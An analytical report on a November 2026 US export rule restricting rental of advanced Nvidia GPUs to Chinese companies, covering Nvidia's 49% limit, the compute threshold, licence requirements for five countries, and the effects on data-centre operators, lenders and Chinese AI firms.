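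| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 | Servers, at eight chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,830 | about 758 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | about 334 | 42 |

The newer B300 is faster than the B200 at 4-bit arithmetic, so the number of B300s would be lower still, probably not much above 200. An official figure supports the table's H200 row. In a January 2026 rule on direct sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave the H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000. Even at 21,000 each, an operator could provide 571 H200s without exceeding the threshold.

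The threshold of several hundred of the world's best processors is high for a university or a small company, but far below the size of the rentals that brought this trade to Washington's attention. ByteDance's 36,000 chips from Aolani Cloud would be about 47 times the threshold if they were all H100s, and 108 times if they were all B200s. The roughly 2,400 chips that four engineers from Beijing rented in Malaysia in 2025 would be about three times the threshold if they were H100s. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model in 2024, and that cluster would also have needed a licence.

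A Chinese company can still do useful work below the threshold. Storing Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes about seventy H100s, so 750 could hold ten copies of the model, with a little memory left over for answering users. The company could also use them to adapt an existing model to a new task or test ideas before a larger run. The rule mainly restricts large training runs and services with many users. BIS seems to have intended this, since the rule's text mentions both training and running advanced models.

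TPP measures the speed of the hardware, not how much calculation a customer does over time. A developer that rents 750 H100s for a year uses 9,000 chip-months and stays below the threshold. One that rents 7,500 for a month uses only 7,500 chip-months but reaches nearly ten times the threshold. The rule therefore favors developers that can train slowly, although a model that takes a year to train may be out of date when it is finished.

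It is also unclear whether BIS counts each Chinese customer separately, because the rule's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Ten Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would be far below the threshold individually but would exceed it together. Since BIS calls the figure an aggregate, an operator would be wise to add up its Chinese customers' computing power until the agency clarifies this.

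### What must existing providers do by February?

Some data centres were already giving Chinese companies more than 12,000,000 TPP when BIS published the rule. Their operators have 90 days from 19 November, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Applying by then may not be enough, because the text requires them to "obtain" the licence in that time. An operator that applies in late January would be relying on BIS to decide unusually quickly.

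For example, an operator that has rented 2,000 H100s to a company in Hangzhou until the end of 2028 could seek a licence, reduce the service to about 750 chips, or end it. Reducing or ending the service may break its contract, depending on whether the contract allows for changes in the law. If it does none of these, it risks "future export restrictions" under the rule and might be unable to buy advanced chips again.

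This is much the same pressure Nvidia can apply, and it too is weak against an operator that doesn't plan to buy more chips. Carrying on would still be risky for the operator. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. If BIS acted on those assertions, an operator could face questions about rentals it had thought lawful at the time. The operator would probably cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions in its defence.

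The rule allows a shorter period of 30 days, with conditions, for certain shipments that were already on their way when it took effect. This period applies to deliveries, so it does not give a data centre more time to serve its Chinese customers.

### Separate licences for five countries

The second main part of the rule covers chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk that they will be diverted. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any of these countries or to transfer them within one. Even a Malaysian rental firm that has never had a Chinese customer has to wait for its supplier to get a licence.

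The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warns that it may impose trade penalties on countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. 박 points out that the new requirement is not a ban on exports to the five countries. Its effect will depend largely on how many licences BIS grants and how long it takes to grant them. BIS had no record of decisions under the rule when it took effect, so companies could only guess at both.

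Companies headquartered in the US, or with an ultimate parent there, do not need this second licence as long as the supplier reports the transaction. This exclusion gives large American cloud companies an advantage over local rental firms. For example, Oracle could receive new chips in Johor while a nearby Singapore competitor waited for BIS to approve a licence.

It does not exempt Oracle from the worldwide control, though. If Oracle used the new chips to give Tencent more than 12,000,000 TPP, that would require a licence under the first part of the rule. A non-American company in Malaysia that wanted to do the same would have to satisfy both parts, while one in Japan would have to deal only with the worldwide control:

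| Buyer of the chips | Location | Licence because of location? | Licence to serve Chinese companies above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud company | Malaysia | No, if the supplier reports it | Yes |
| Singapore rental firm | Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese rental firm | Japan | No | Yes |

Two other parts of the rule affect rentals less directly. One formally repeals the AI diffusion rule, which BIS never enforced. The other makes it harder for some chip designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are headquartered, to have advanced processors made in foreign factories without a licence.

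### The rule and the 49% limit compared

Nvidia's limit concerns the share of an operator's business that goes to Chinese customers, while the rule concerns the amount of computing power those customers get. The two can give opposite results. Suppose a large operator and a small one each have a single data centre full of H100s, and Nvidia measures its limit by counting chips.

| | Large operator | Small operator |
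|---|---|---|
| H100s in total | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Rented to Chinese companies | 5,000 | 700 |
| Chinese share | 10% | 70% |
| TPP for Chinese companies | 79 million | 11 million |
| Within Nvidia's 49% limit? | Yes | No, if it applies to all of the business |
| Licence under the worldwide control? | Yes | No |

The large operator could have ignored Nvidia's limit, but it provides almost seven times the TPP that the rule allows without a licence, and finding more American customers would not change that. The small operator is well above Nvidia's 49% limit but just below the rule's threshold. It could meet Nvidia's limit by signing more customers from other countries. If it replaced its 700 H100s with 700 B200s, it would need a licence too, because the new chips have a combined TPP of about 25 million.

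The two restrictions allow the same number of Chinese-rented chips, roughly 758, at an operator with about 1,550 H100s. For B200s, the equivalent is an operator with about 680 chips. Smaller operators reach Nvidia's 49% limit first, and larger ones reach the rule's threshold first. Most of the well-known rentals involve operators far above this size, so the rule is much stricter for them than Nvidia's limit unless BIS grants a licence.

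Even with a licence, an operator could still have to follow Nvidia's limit. BIS might allow it to rent 80% of its chips to Chinese companies, and Nvidia might then refuse to sell it more. None of the reports indicates that Nvidia has withdrawn the limit. The other differences are as follows:

| | 49% limit | November rule |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Oral instruction from a supplier | US federal regulation |
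| Existing services | Reportedly exempt | Licence needed by about 17 February 2027 if above the threshold |
| Who counts as Chinese | Not reported | Headquarters or ultimate parent in China, including Hong Kong; Macau also counts |
| Going above the line | No procedure reported | Licence, decided case by case |
| Recommendation systems | No exception reported | Exempt, with conditions |

Radar Digital's *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (2026) noted that it was unclear from the start how binding Nvidia's instruction was. An operator that ignored it risked its relationship with an important supplier. By contrast, breaking US export law can bring civil fines and, for deliberate violations, prison. The law can also apply to an operator that never intends to buy another Nvidia chip.

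The written rule gives operators options that Nvidia's oral limit did not. They can read the definition of a Chinese company, ask a lawyer whether two sites count as linked, and apply for permission to do more than the rule allows. They can also object publicly until the comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

Nvidia's own liability may now depend on what it learns from the customer lists it collects from neoclouds. It is therefore hard to tell whether an operator that turned away a Chinese customer after 19 November was following the limit, the rule or a supplier's cautious reading of the rule.

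### Nvidia's response to the rule

Nvidia began warning customers before the rule took effect. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, reported on 17 November that the company had told them they could face legal action for serving Chinese clients. The Russian news site Lenta.ru, citing CNBC, added that Nvidia saw a risk of prosecution for itself as well as its customers. After the warning, customers could no longer assume that they could safely do almost half their business with Chinese companies, as the 49% limit had implied.

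Under the rule, an operator outside the five listed countries can still provide Chinese companies with up to 12,000,000 TPP without a licence, so the rule does not require the blanket refusals by sellers of Nvidia chips that Stan relayed on 26 November. A seller may still find it safer to refuse completely, because a customer that starts with 300 H100s for a Chinese company can later add 500 more and cross the threshold.

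On the same day, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro told buyers that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. A Reuters summary in The Straits Times links the halt to the new licence requirements, not to the 49% limit. Nvidia, Dell and Supermicro did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

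This shipment suspension goes further than the rule in at least one way. The rule lets a supplier deliver chips once it has a licence, or without one if the buyer is a qualifying American company, but the summary of the report mentions no exception for American buyers. Nvidia may be stopping all deliveries while it works out which orders need a licence, since a pause of a few weeks is simpler than checking every buyer's ownership and customers. The same licence requirement applies in Brazil, which is not among the four countries in the report.

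The Financial Times' three sources did not know whether the suspension would be temporary. On 28 November, EconoTimes' *Nvidia asks partners to hold server shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026) still described the shipments as on hold, and no outlet had reported a resumption by early December.

Nvidia also changed how it supervises its compliance. When it reinstated Huang, Nvidia announced that independent directors had formed a committee on national security and export controls, and that it would hire a chief compliance officer. The officer will report to a board committee, whereas Nvidia reportedly left checks on the 49% limit to its sales and regional teams.

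## How did GPU rental firms and data-centre operators respond?

Operators have said very little in public about the 49% limit. Most of their known actions in November 2026 followed the US export rule of 19 November or the US government's decision a few days later to blacklist Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China. Companies put thousands of Nvidia chips up for sale, and data centres in Asia looked for American customers. Lenders also became more careful about operators with Chinese tenants.

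### Reactions to the limit before the rule

According to Sputnik's Chinese-language service, an unnamed Singapore cloud company told the Financial Times for its 3 November article that cloud companies would struggle to comply because it is hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the US. The company also predicted that strict enforcement would "definitely hurt business", as Udinmwen quotes it.

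The group's complaint is plausible, because American AI companies rent the most computing power and mostly use large American cloud providers or build their own data centres. A rental firm in Singapore would have to persuade them to trust an unfamiliar supplier with valuable models. Local companies are easier to reach but rarely need thousands of linked GPUs. But the group also had an interest in making the limit sound unworkable. Garcia Herrero's estimate that Chinese companies hold about a third of Southeast Asia's working capacity suggests that many operators found other customers, although her figures cover data-centre space rather than GPU rentals.

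Reactions from named companies are hard to find. A rental firm that complained publicly would draw attention to its Chinese business and might annoy the supplier it depends on. The limit also applied only to new contracts, so some firms may have had nothing to change yet.

Some firms were clearly exposed, though. Dina (2026), in *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*, relays a Financial Times report that ByteDance brought in nearly 75% of the 2025 sales of Nscale, a British GPU rental firm, by renting 2,304 B200 chips in Norway. If Nvidia counted existing business by revenue, Nscale would have had to roughly triple its other sales to get under 49%. One large contract with another customer could be enough, because 2,304 chips is a modest cluster. The November rule is a harder problem. The Norwegian cluster has nearly seven times the computing power that an operator can provide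 to Chinese companies without a licence, so Nscale would need a licence by February 2027 if the rental is still running.

By 17 November, rental firms had a clearer idea of what Nvidia might do. For now, it would not supply firms that rent more than half their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia warns chip buyers of legal risks tied to China AI access* (2026) and Stan. BIS had announced its rule two days earlier, so firms had little time to plan around Nvidia's limit alone.

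### Unsold chips and new customers

Stan reported on 26 November that sellers have put thousands of Nvidia B300s on the market since the rule took effect, many originally meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. At the official price of about $600,000 for an eight-GPU server, every thousand chips cost roughly $75 million. An owner that borrowed to buy them has to keep paying interest while the chips sit unused and newer models reduce their value.

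Selling them locally may not be simple, because a resale within Malaysia, for example, can now need a US licence unless the buyer is American. Stan also reports that Asian data centres are courting American buyers, and the licence requirement may be one reason. American customers would help an operator stay under Nvidia's limit as well, but it is too early to tell how many will sign.

B300 rental prices fell by about 7% in the month before Stan's article. That month included the first news of the limit, Jensen Huang's resignation and the new rule, so the fall can't be attributed to any one of them. A price cut of this size is also much less serious for a rental firm than losing a customer. Suppose, with invented prices, that a firm rents out 1,000 B300s around the clock at $6 an hour each and earns about $52.6 million a year. A 7% cut costs it about $3.7 million a year. If its only customer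 leaves and nobody replaces it, the firm loses all of that income and still has to pay for the chips and the building.

Nvidia's shipment suspension created a different problem for firms in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. A rental firm may already have leased space for the delayed servers, and may have to start paying rent on a fixed date even if they haven't arrived. This can happen even to a firm with no Chinese customers, which Nvidia's 49% limit would not have affected.

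Stan reported in the same article that sellers refuse to supply neoclouds that rent any capacity to Chinese companies. This forces some firms to choose between their Chinese customers and new chips. A firm that plans to grow will probably give up its Chinese customers. One with older chips and several years left on a profitable Chinese contract might keep the contract, if the rule allows it, and stop buying chips.

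Firms have a few other options, but there is less evidence that anyone is using them:

- **Separating Chinese customers' capacity.** Morrison Foerster suggested this for operators with linked sites. An operator might give Chinese customers their own cluster with no fast connection to the rest. It could then no longer lend them idle chips from elsewhere, or use theirs when demand is low. So far this is a lawyer's suggestion, not a reported change.
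- **Buying other chips.** Chen Jingwei told Yicai Global that he expects some Southeast Asian operators to adopt alternatives, including Chinese AI chips, but that the Chinese ones still need time to mature. This is a prediction. Advanced chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, would free a firm from Nvidia's limit but not from the rule, which covers American AI chips whoever designed them.

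Singapore firms also had to deal with the Megaspeed scandal. In CNA's *Nvidia-Megaspeed saga could squeeze Singapore's room in chips space* (2026), published the day before BIS announced the rule, analysts predicted the scandal could slow these firms' business. It may be hard to separate that effect from the others even later, because a supplier that takes an extra month to check a Singapore buyer may be worried about smuggling, the rule and the buyer's Chinese share all at once.

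### DayOne leases buildings, not chips

DayOne is the best-documented operator because it applied in October 2026 to sell shares in the US and had to disclose its finances. It began as the international business of GDS, a Chinese data-centre operator, and became independent in 2025. It has sites in ten markets, including Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Japan and Finland.

DayOne does not appear to buy GPUs for its customers. According to 杨 (2026), in *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克*, it leases space, power and cooling by the megawatt, and customers install their own servers. Nvidia therefore can't pressure DayOne by delaying its next chip order. The 49% limit reportedly applies to Nvidia's cloud customers, so it probably does not cover DayOne.

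The limit can still cover DayOne's tenants. One tenant, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit Speedmatrix, leased 18 megawatts. That would be enough for roughly 10,000 Blackwell GPUs at about 1.8 kilowatts each, including each chip's share of server and network power. Rental firms like Speedmatrix buy from Nvidia, so Nvidia could refuse to sell them more chips if too many of their customers were Chinese.

The effect on ByteDance is less clear. It can't buy advanced Nvidia chips without a US licence, so any in the halls it leases from DayOne may belong to another company that rents them to ByteDance, and the limit would apply to that company. But ByteDance may not use much of the space to train AI models. According to 杨, it has booked 838 megawatts in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland for video and e-commerce. Some of that work needs ordinary servers and storage, and some is recommendation, which the November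 rule exempts under certain conditions. DayOne reports capacity in megawatts rather than GPUs, so its figures don't show how much of ByteDance's space the limit affects.

*字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (智东西, 2026) and *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？* (郑, 2026) report the figures below from DayOne's application. The combined share of the two largest customers comes from 황.

| DayOne | Figure |
|---|---|
| Capacity in service, September 2026 | 962 MW |
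| Capacity under construction, September 2026 | 1,328 MW |
| Capacity that customers have booked | about 2,300 MW |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | $512 million |
| Share from the largest customer | 69.2% |
| Share from the two largest customers | 84.3% |
| Cash from operations, first half of 2026 | $14 million |
| Spending on land, buildings and equipment, first half of 2026 | $3.11 billion |
| Borrowings, end of June 2026 | $4.43 billion |

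DayOne has 2,290 megawatts of capacity in service or under construction, almost exactly what customers have booked, so it seems to have tenants for nearly all of it. The greater danger is that a tenant breaks its commitment, or that DayOne can't find tenants for its next projects. It has land and power for about 2,300 megawatts more.

DayOne will also depend less on ByteDance if its other customers keep their bookings. ByteDance accounts for 69% of DayOne's current revenue, but its 838 megawatts are about 36% of the total. 杨 puts ByteDance's share of future contracts at less than half.

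The American company Oracle is DayOne's second-largest customer, with about 15% of first-half revenue. Oracle has reportedly agreed to rent chips to Tencent. If it uses DayOne's buildings to serve Chinese customers, restrictions on Chinese rentals could affect both of DayOne's main sources of income.

### How a lease to one tenant pays for a data centre

In the first half of 2026, DayOne spent more than 200 times as much on construction as it earned in cash from its operations. It can do this because investors have put in about $6.4 billion since 2022 and banks will lend against its customers' leases.

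Once an operator has land, a grid connection and a signed lease with a large tenant, a bank estimates how much rent will be left each year after running costs, and lends an amount whose yearly repayments are comfortably below that figure. It pays out the loan in stages during construction. The tenant starts paying rent once its halls are ready, and the operator uses the rent to repay the loan or to replace it with a longer one.

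Most of DayOne's contracts run for 10 to 15 years, and they are generally "take-or-pay", so the customer owes the rent even if it leaves the space empty. A bank that lends against a ByteDance lease is relying mainly on ByteDance's ability to pay, not DayOne's. It would lend much less against a group of customers who could all leave after a month.

Take-or-pay leases also partly protect a landlord from chip restrictions. If Nvidia stops deliveries, the tenant still owes rent for a hall without servers. But the lease might allow the tenant to leave if the law changes, and a tenant that can't pay may leave anyway. A small rental firm is more likely to run out of money than ByteDance.

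In this invented example, an operator in Johor builds a 100-megawatt data centre for $1 billion. It borrows $700 million of that at 7% interest over 15 years, so it pays the bank about $77 million a year. Tenants pay $1.5 million a year per megawatt and buy their own electricity. Running the site costs $20 million a year, plus $100,000 for every megawatt in use. One Chinese tenant leases 70 megawatts, and several smaller customers lease the other 30.

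| Per year | With the large tenant | After it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity leased | 100 MW | 30 MW |
| Rent | $150 million | $45 million |
| Running costs | $30 million | $23 million |
| Cash available for the loan | $120 million | $22 million |
| Loan payments | $77 million | $77 million |
| Surplus or shortfall | $43 million surplus | $55 million shortfall |

The operator has plenty of cash while the tenant stays. Once the tenant leaves, rental income falls by 70%, but loan payments don't change and running costs fall only a little. Savings equal to six months of loan payments, about $38 million, would cover the shortfall for roughly eight months.

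In that time it would have to lease about 40 of the 70 empty megawatts at the old rent to pay the bank, or 50 if new customers paid 20% less. The bank could also step in earlier. Loan agreements often require cash flow to exceed payments by a set margin. If that margin were 30%, the operator would break the agreement with fewer than about 86 megawatts leased in total, even if it could still make every payment.

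The operator could survive a smaller cut. If the large tenant were a GPU rental firm that had to drop some Chinese customers and gave back 30 megawatts, the operator would still have 70 megawatts leased and could just afford the loan. Nvidia's limit, applied gradually to new contracts, would be more likely to cause a partial loss like this than the tenant's sudden departure.

DayOne is much larger than this operator and spreads its debt over many sites, but losing its main customer, ByteDance, would be serious for it too. Without ByteDance, its revenue in the first half of 2026 would have been about $158 million. At an assumed rate of 6%, six months' interest on its $4.43 billion of borrowings would be $133 million, leaving about $25 million to pay staff, cover other running costs and repay the loans. In October, DayOne secured another $3.67 billion of financing for Johor, which could raise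 its debt to about $8.1 billion if it borrows the full amount on top of existing loans. However, nothing suggests that ByteDance plans to leave, and neither the limit nor the rule cancels a lease on a building.

### More questions from lenders and investors

Lenders were worried about some tenants long before the 49% limit became public. In February 2026 Bridge Data Centres, an operator owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital, removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian facilities after the US government began investigating the company. US banks that had lent money for the site then tightened their loan documents to protect themselves in case someone broke US law, according to *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). Under such terms, a tenant's breach of the law can often put the borrower in breach of its loan. For example, an operator may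 have to promise that no tenant is breaking export law, and the bank may be able to demand repayment if that promise is false.

DayOne later moved to break with Megaspeed because of a US blacklisting rather than Nvidia's limit. It began contacting its lenders on 24 November, immediately after the US government put Megaspeed and units such as Speedmatrix on the Entity List. Companies on that list need a US licence to buy AI chips and other advanced technology. DayOne told banks that it would formally end its relationship with Speedmatrix within 90 days, and it had not yet done so in early December.

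DayOne can do without Speedmatrix, whose 18 megawatts are less than 2% of DayOne's capacity in service, but losing ByteDance would put DayOne's loans at risk.

Yicai Global reported on 1 December that lenders had delayed extending the loans of an unnamed company with a data centre in Malaysia and many Chinese clients, saying they needed to carry out due diligence. This is the clearest sign of wider trouble with lending, but Yicai treats the delay as an effect of the US export restrictions, not of Nvidia's limit.

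A delay in refinancing can be expensive even if lenders have not refused. Construction loans often fall due before the building has earned enough to repay them, so operators expect to extend or replace the loans. If lenders are still checking tenants when a loan is due, the operator may have to accept a higher interest rate or ask its owners for cash, and it may have trouble starting its next building. One company's experience does not yet show that lenders across Malaysia have become stricter.

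At least one bank was still lending in November. On the 5th, two days after the Financial Times article, DayOne obtained a loan of HK$1.86 billion ($237 million) to refinance and expand a data centre in Hong Kong. The loan is weak evidence that the limit did not worry lenders, because the bank had probably negotiated it for weeks. The limit also made little difference to that site, since US rules already restricted shipments of advanced Nvidia chips to Hong Kong.

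DayOne's plan to sell shares also ran into trouble, but the trouble began before news of the limit. It published its application on 5 October and hoped to raise up to $5 billion. By 21 October it was considering cutting that to between $2.5 billion and $3 billion, or postponing the sale, according to 郑. Other data-centre companies had similar difficulties. Firmus, an Australian company that Nvidia backs, shelved a $5 billion share sale on 9 October, and AirTrunk later postponed a listing in Singapore. Investors in Firmus had worried about its debt, its short record and the size of its building plans. They could have the same concerns about a fast-growing operator with no Chinese customers.

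By 3 December DayOne's sale was on hold, and people familiar with the matter said it might happen in 2027. They said DayOne would have to cut all its links to Megaspeed before investors would consider it again. The Megaspeed scandal therefore seems to have made an existing problem worse. DayOne has some time, because its agreement with earlier investors lets them demand a formal process for getting their money out only if it has not listed by the end of 2030.

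A slowdown in construction is still a prediction. An AI chip industry insider told Yicai Global that Southeast Asia couldn't use all the computing power its data centres would produce if they could no longer sell it to China, so companies would build fewer of them. Chen expected a milder effect, with "some impact" on large AI data centres already under construction. The two views may both be right, because sites designed for thousands of GPUs are at greater risk than those that mainly store videos and process orders.

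### Operators with American customers, and possible winners

An operator with large American technology companies as tenants is in a better position, as 황 pointed out before the rule, because other customers can make up for lost Chinese demand. How much better depends on which restriction is involved. For a data centre in Malaysia, the differences look roughly like this:

| Main tenant | 49% limit | November rule | Shipment suspension |
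|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud company with few Chinese customers | Little effect | No country licence if the supplier reports the delivery | New servers delayed |
| Local GPU rental firm with mostly Chinese customers | Tenant may lose future chips | Licences needed for new chips and for large Chinese rentals | New servers delayed |
| Chinese company that leases the space itself | May affect whoever owns the GPUs | Licence needed for large AI workloads, but not for qualifying recommendation systems | New servers delayed |

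The suspension removes part of the American tenants' advantage for now, but they would regain it if Nvidia resumed deliveries first to buyers that don't need a country licence.

The limit alone could have benefited a different group of firms, cloud companies with few Chinese customers. They had room to take on customers that other firms turned away, and could have charged them more. But they had only sixteen days between the first public report of the limit and the start of the rule, which applies however small a provider's Chinese share is.

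Some operators may have gained from the rule before it took effect. 황 noted that Chinese companies were trying to secure overseas computing power ahead of the restrictions, which could help data centres in the short term. An operator with idle chips in early November could probably ask for a high price. One that had borrowed to buy more chips for the same customers would benefit less, since it might have to end or shrink the contract by February.

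Moving to another country avoids only some of the restrictions. DayOne's sites in Japan, Finland and Spain are outside the five countries where every delivery of advanced chips may need a licence, and ByteDance has already booked space in Finland. But the worldwide part of the rule still applies, so moving would not give ByteDance the right to use a large cluster for AI training.

Among customers, companies outside China that need to rent GPUs may benefit most. If B300s meant for Chinese customers become available to others, a start-up in Singapore or Tokyo could get them sooner and at a lower price. Owners of finished data centres could also do reasonably well in the long run. Other tenants can use the halls, cooling systems and grid connections after the current chips are obsolete, and these data centres would face less new competition if construction slowed. However, their owners would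 have to keep up loan payments until the new tenants arrived.

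## How did Chinese AI companies try to keep their access to Nvidia chips?

In the second week of November 2026, Chinese AI companies tried to reserve more Nvidia chips abroad. This was after the Financial Times reported the 49% limit but before the US government announced its rule. The companies feared new American legislation, and no outlet reported that the limit prompted the attempt. By early December, almost every way of getting a large number of Nvidia chips depended on a US licence, Chinese import approval or smugglers.

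### The rush for overseas capacity

The main account of the rush is AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters story of 12 November. Three unnamed people told Reuters that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to secure capacity abroad, that some companies had contacted data-centre operators about reserving it, and that smaller AI labs were thinking of approaching large rental firms in Southeast Asia.

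The story does not name these companies or give a country, contract length, price or number of chips. It describes discussions and enquiries but no signed contracts, so the amount of capacity sold or leased may have been small.

According to the three people, the companies worried that the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would help the Remote Access Security Act pass the Senate. Restrictions came sooner than they expected, because BIS announced its rule three days later without waiting for Congress. A company that first called an operator on 12 November had one week before the rule took effect. If its chips were not running by then, it might not get the 90 days that the rule allows for existing services.

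Moonshot is the only company that an outlet named as looking for capacity around this time. Hess reported on 6 November, three days after the news of the limit, that the company was seeking Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds. The search could easily have begun before that news.

### Why existing leases became more valuable

Nvidia's limit reportedly applied only to new contracts, so Chinese companies could keep the chips they already leased. Those seeking new leases had to find an operator still below the 49% limit. With fewer operators available, new Chinese customers would probably have to pay more, which would make existing leases at the old prices more valuable.

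For example, suppose a company in Hangzhou rents 1,000 B300s from an operator in Japan for $5 an hour each. If new Chinese customers have to pay $7, the lease saves the company about $17.5 million a year, or about $35 million over the two years left on it. These prices are invented, and nobody has reported how the limit affected the price of a new Chinese contract.

The company would also hesitate to give up chips it did not need for a few months, because if it wanted them back later, the operator might have no room for another Chinese contract. If many tenants kept idle chips for this reason, the limit would make the shortage worse. An option to renew could be worth even more than the lease itself, provided Nvidia did not treat a renewal as a new contract.

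The November rule then removed much of this value. The 1,000 B300s in the example are far above the rule's threshold, so the operator needs a licence by about 17 February 2027 to continue. Without one, the company would save $2 per chip-hour for only 90 more days, or about $4.3 million in total. A small lease keeps more of its value, because an operator with no other Chinese customers could continue to rent out 150 B300s without a licence. The tenant would also have trouble replacing that lease, now that some sellers refuse to supply firms that have any Chinese customers.

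### Renting abroad after the rule

If the 49% limit had been the only restriction, a Chinese company could have looked for an operator with many non-Chinese customers. Nscale, which relied on ByteDance for most of its 2025 sales, shows how an operator could reduce its share of Chinese business by adding other customers. Its contract was with ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring (SG) Pte Ltd (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). That business helped Nscale win contracts worth billions of dollars with Microsoft and the American AI company Anthropic.

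Nscale also signed more Chinese customers. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) reported on 1 December that Nscale had agreements worth about $3 billion with Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese companies. If Nvidia measured the limit by contract value, Nscale would need about $3.1 billion in contracts with other customers to comply. Its Microsoft and Anthropic contracts may well be worth that much, so it could have complied without losing any Chinese customers.

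The rule is a much bigger obstacle for these agreements. Tencent plans to lease about 6,000 GB300 chips at Nscale's site in Indonesia, according to unnamed sources cited by the Financial Times and reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). If each chip has the computing power of a B300, the deal is nearly thirty times the amount the rule allows without a licence. New chips for Indonesia also need a country licence, and Nvidia has suspended server shipments there. According to EconoTimes, the agreements are at different stages, and some capacity may never become available.

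Other countries are easier to supply. On 14 November, 황 relayed a report by The Information that the draft rule listed seven countries, including Norway and South Africa, but the published rule lists only five and omits both. A supplier can therefore still deliver chips to Norway without a country licence, although the worldwide control applies. A Chinese company that moved its work to Norway would risk the US adding the country to the list, which it has apparently considered once already.

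American cloud companies were perhaps the most promising option before the rule because they had many other customers. Tencent's deal with Oracle for 100,000 chips is worth $7 billion, according to *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026). That is $70,000 per chip, or about $8 an hour if the lease runs for one year and $2.66 if it runs for three.

Oracle can avoid the country licences, but even if all 100,000 chips were H100s, they would have more than 130 times the computing power that the rule allows without a licence. The draft that 황 described would have exempted American data centres from the country licences only if they blocked remote access from China. The US government therefore does not seem to have intended the exemption to let Chinese companies keep renting.

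### Which Nvidia chips could Chinese companies buy legally?

Nvidia's legal sales to China had been unreliable since April 2025, when the US government began requiring a licence for the H20. The government allowed sales again that summer, and Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue, but Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia also designed a weaker graphics card for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering it.

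The H200 is a much better chip for training than either of these, and for a while both governments seemed willing to let some through:

| Date | H200 sales to China |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | President Trump says he will allow sales to approved Chinese customers |
| January 2026 | The US begins to review export applications individually |
| March | The US government considers a cap of 75,000 chips per buyer |
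| May | Reuters reports that the US has approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent |
| July | More buyers have US licences, but deliveries are still negligible |
| August | The first deliveries reach ByteDance and Tencent |
| Early November | About 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong |
| 17 November | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping licensed H200-generation products to China |

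By August, the US limit had apparently risen above the March proposal. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. A month earlier, Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, wrote that Washington and Beijing were both still scrutinizing the trade.

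By November, Chinese import approval was the clearest obstacle. The figure of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters story. One person said several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent months. That is a tenth of both the allowance James reported and what Tencent agreed to rent from Oracle. The same story cites a July report by The Information that China might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, which Beijing wanted companies to use for training.

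An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong equal almost 60% of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies were using remotely in April. Beijing could therefore replace a good part of the overseas capacity by approving imports of these chips.

But the size of the stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. For 600,000 chips, that would be only $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price. Nvidia may not have recorded most of the chips as sold, or the two people may have overestimated the number.

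Kress said that Nvidia had stopped shipping these products to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia had also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter. Neither article connects the halt to the 49% limit, which concerns rentals.

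Chinese companies' other legal option was to buy Nvidia's weaker cards. In October, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s at a total list price of over $35 billion, or roughly $11,700 each. That total is almost fifteen times Nvidia's H200-generation sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. But Nvidia may not have delivered all of these cards, and Downing judged in early November that the supply of cards that comply with US rules was also running short. Kress's statement did not cover these cards, so it is unclear from the halt whether Nvidia is still delivering them.

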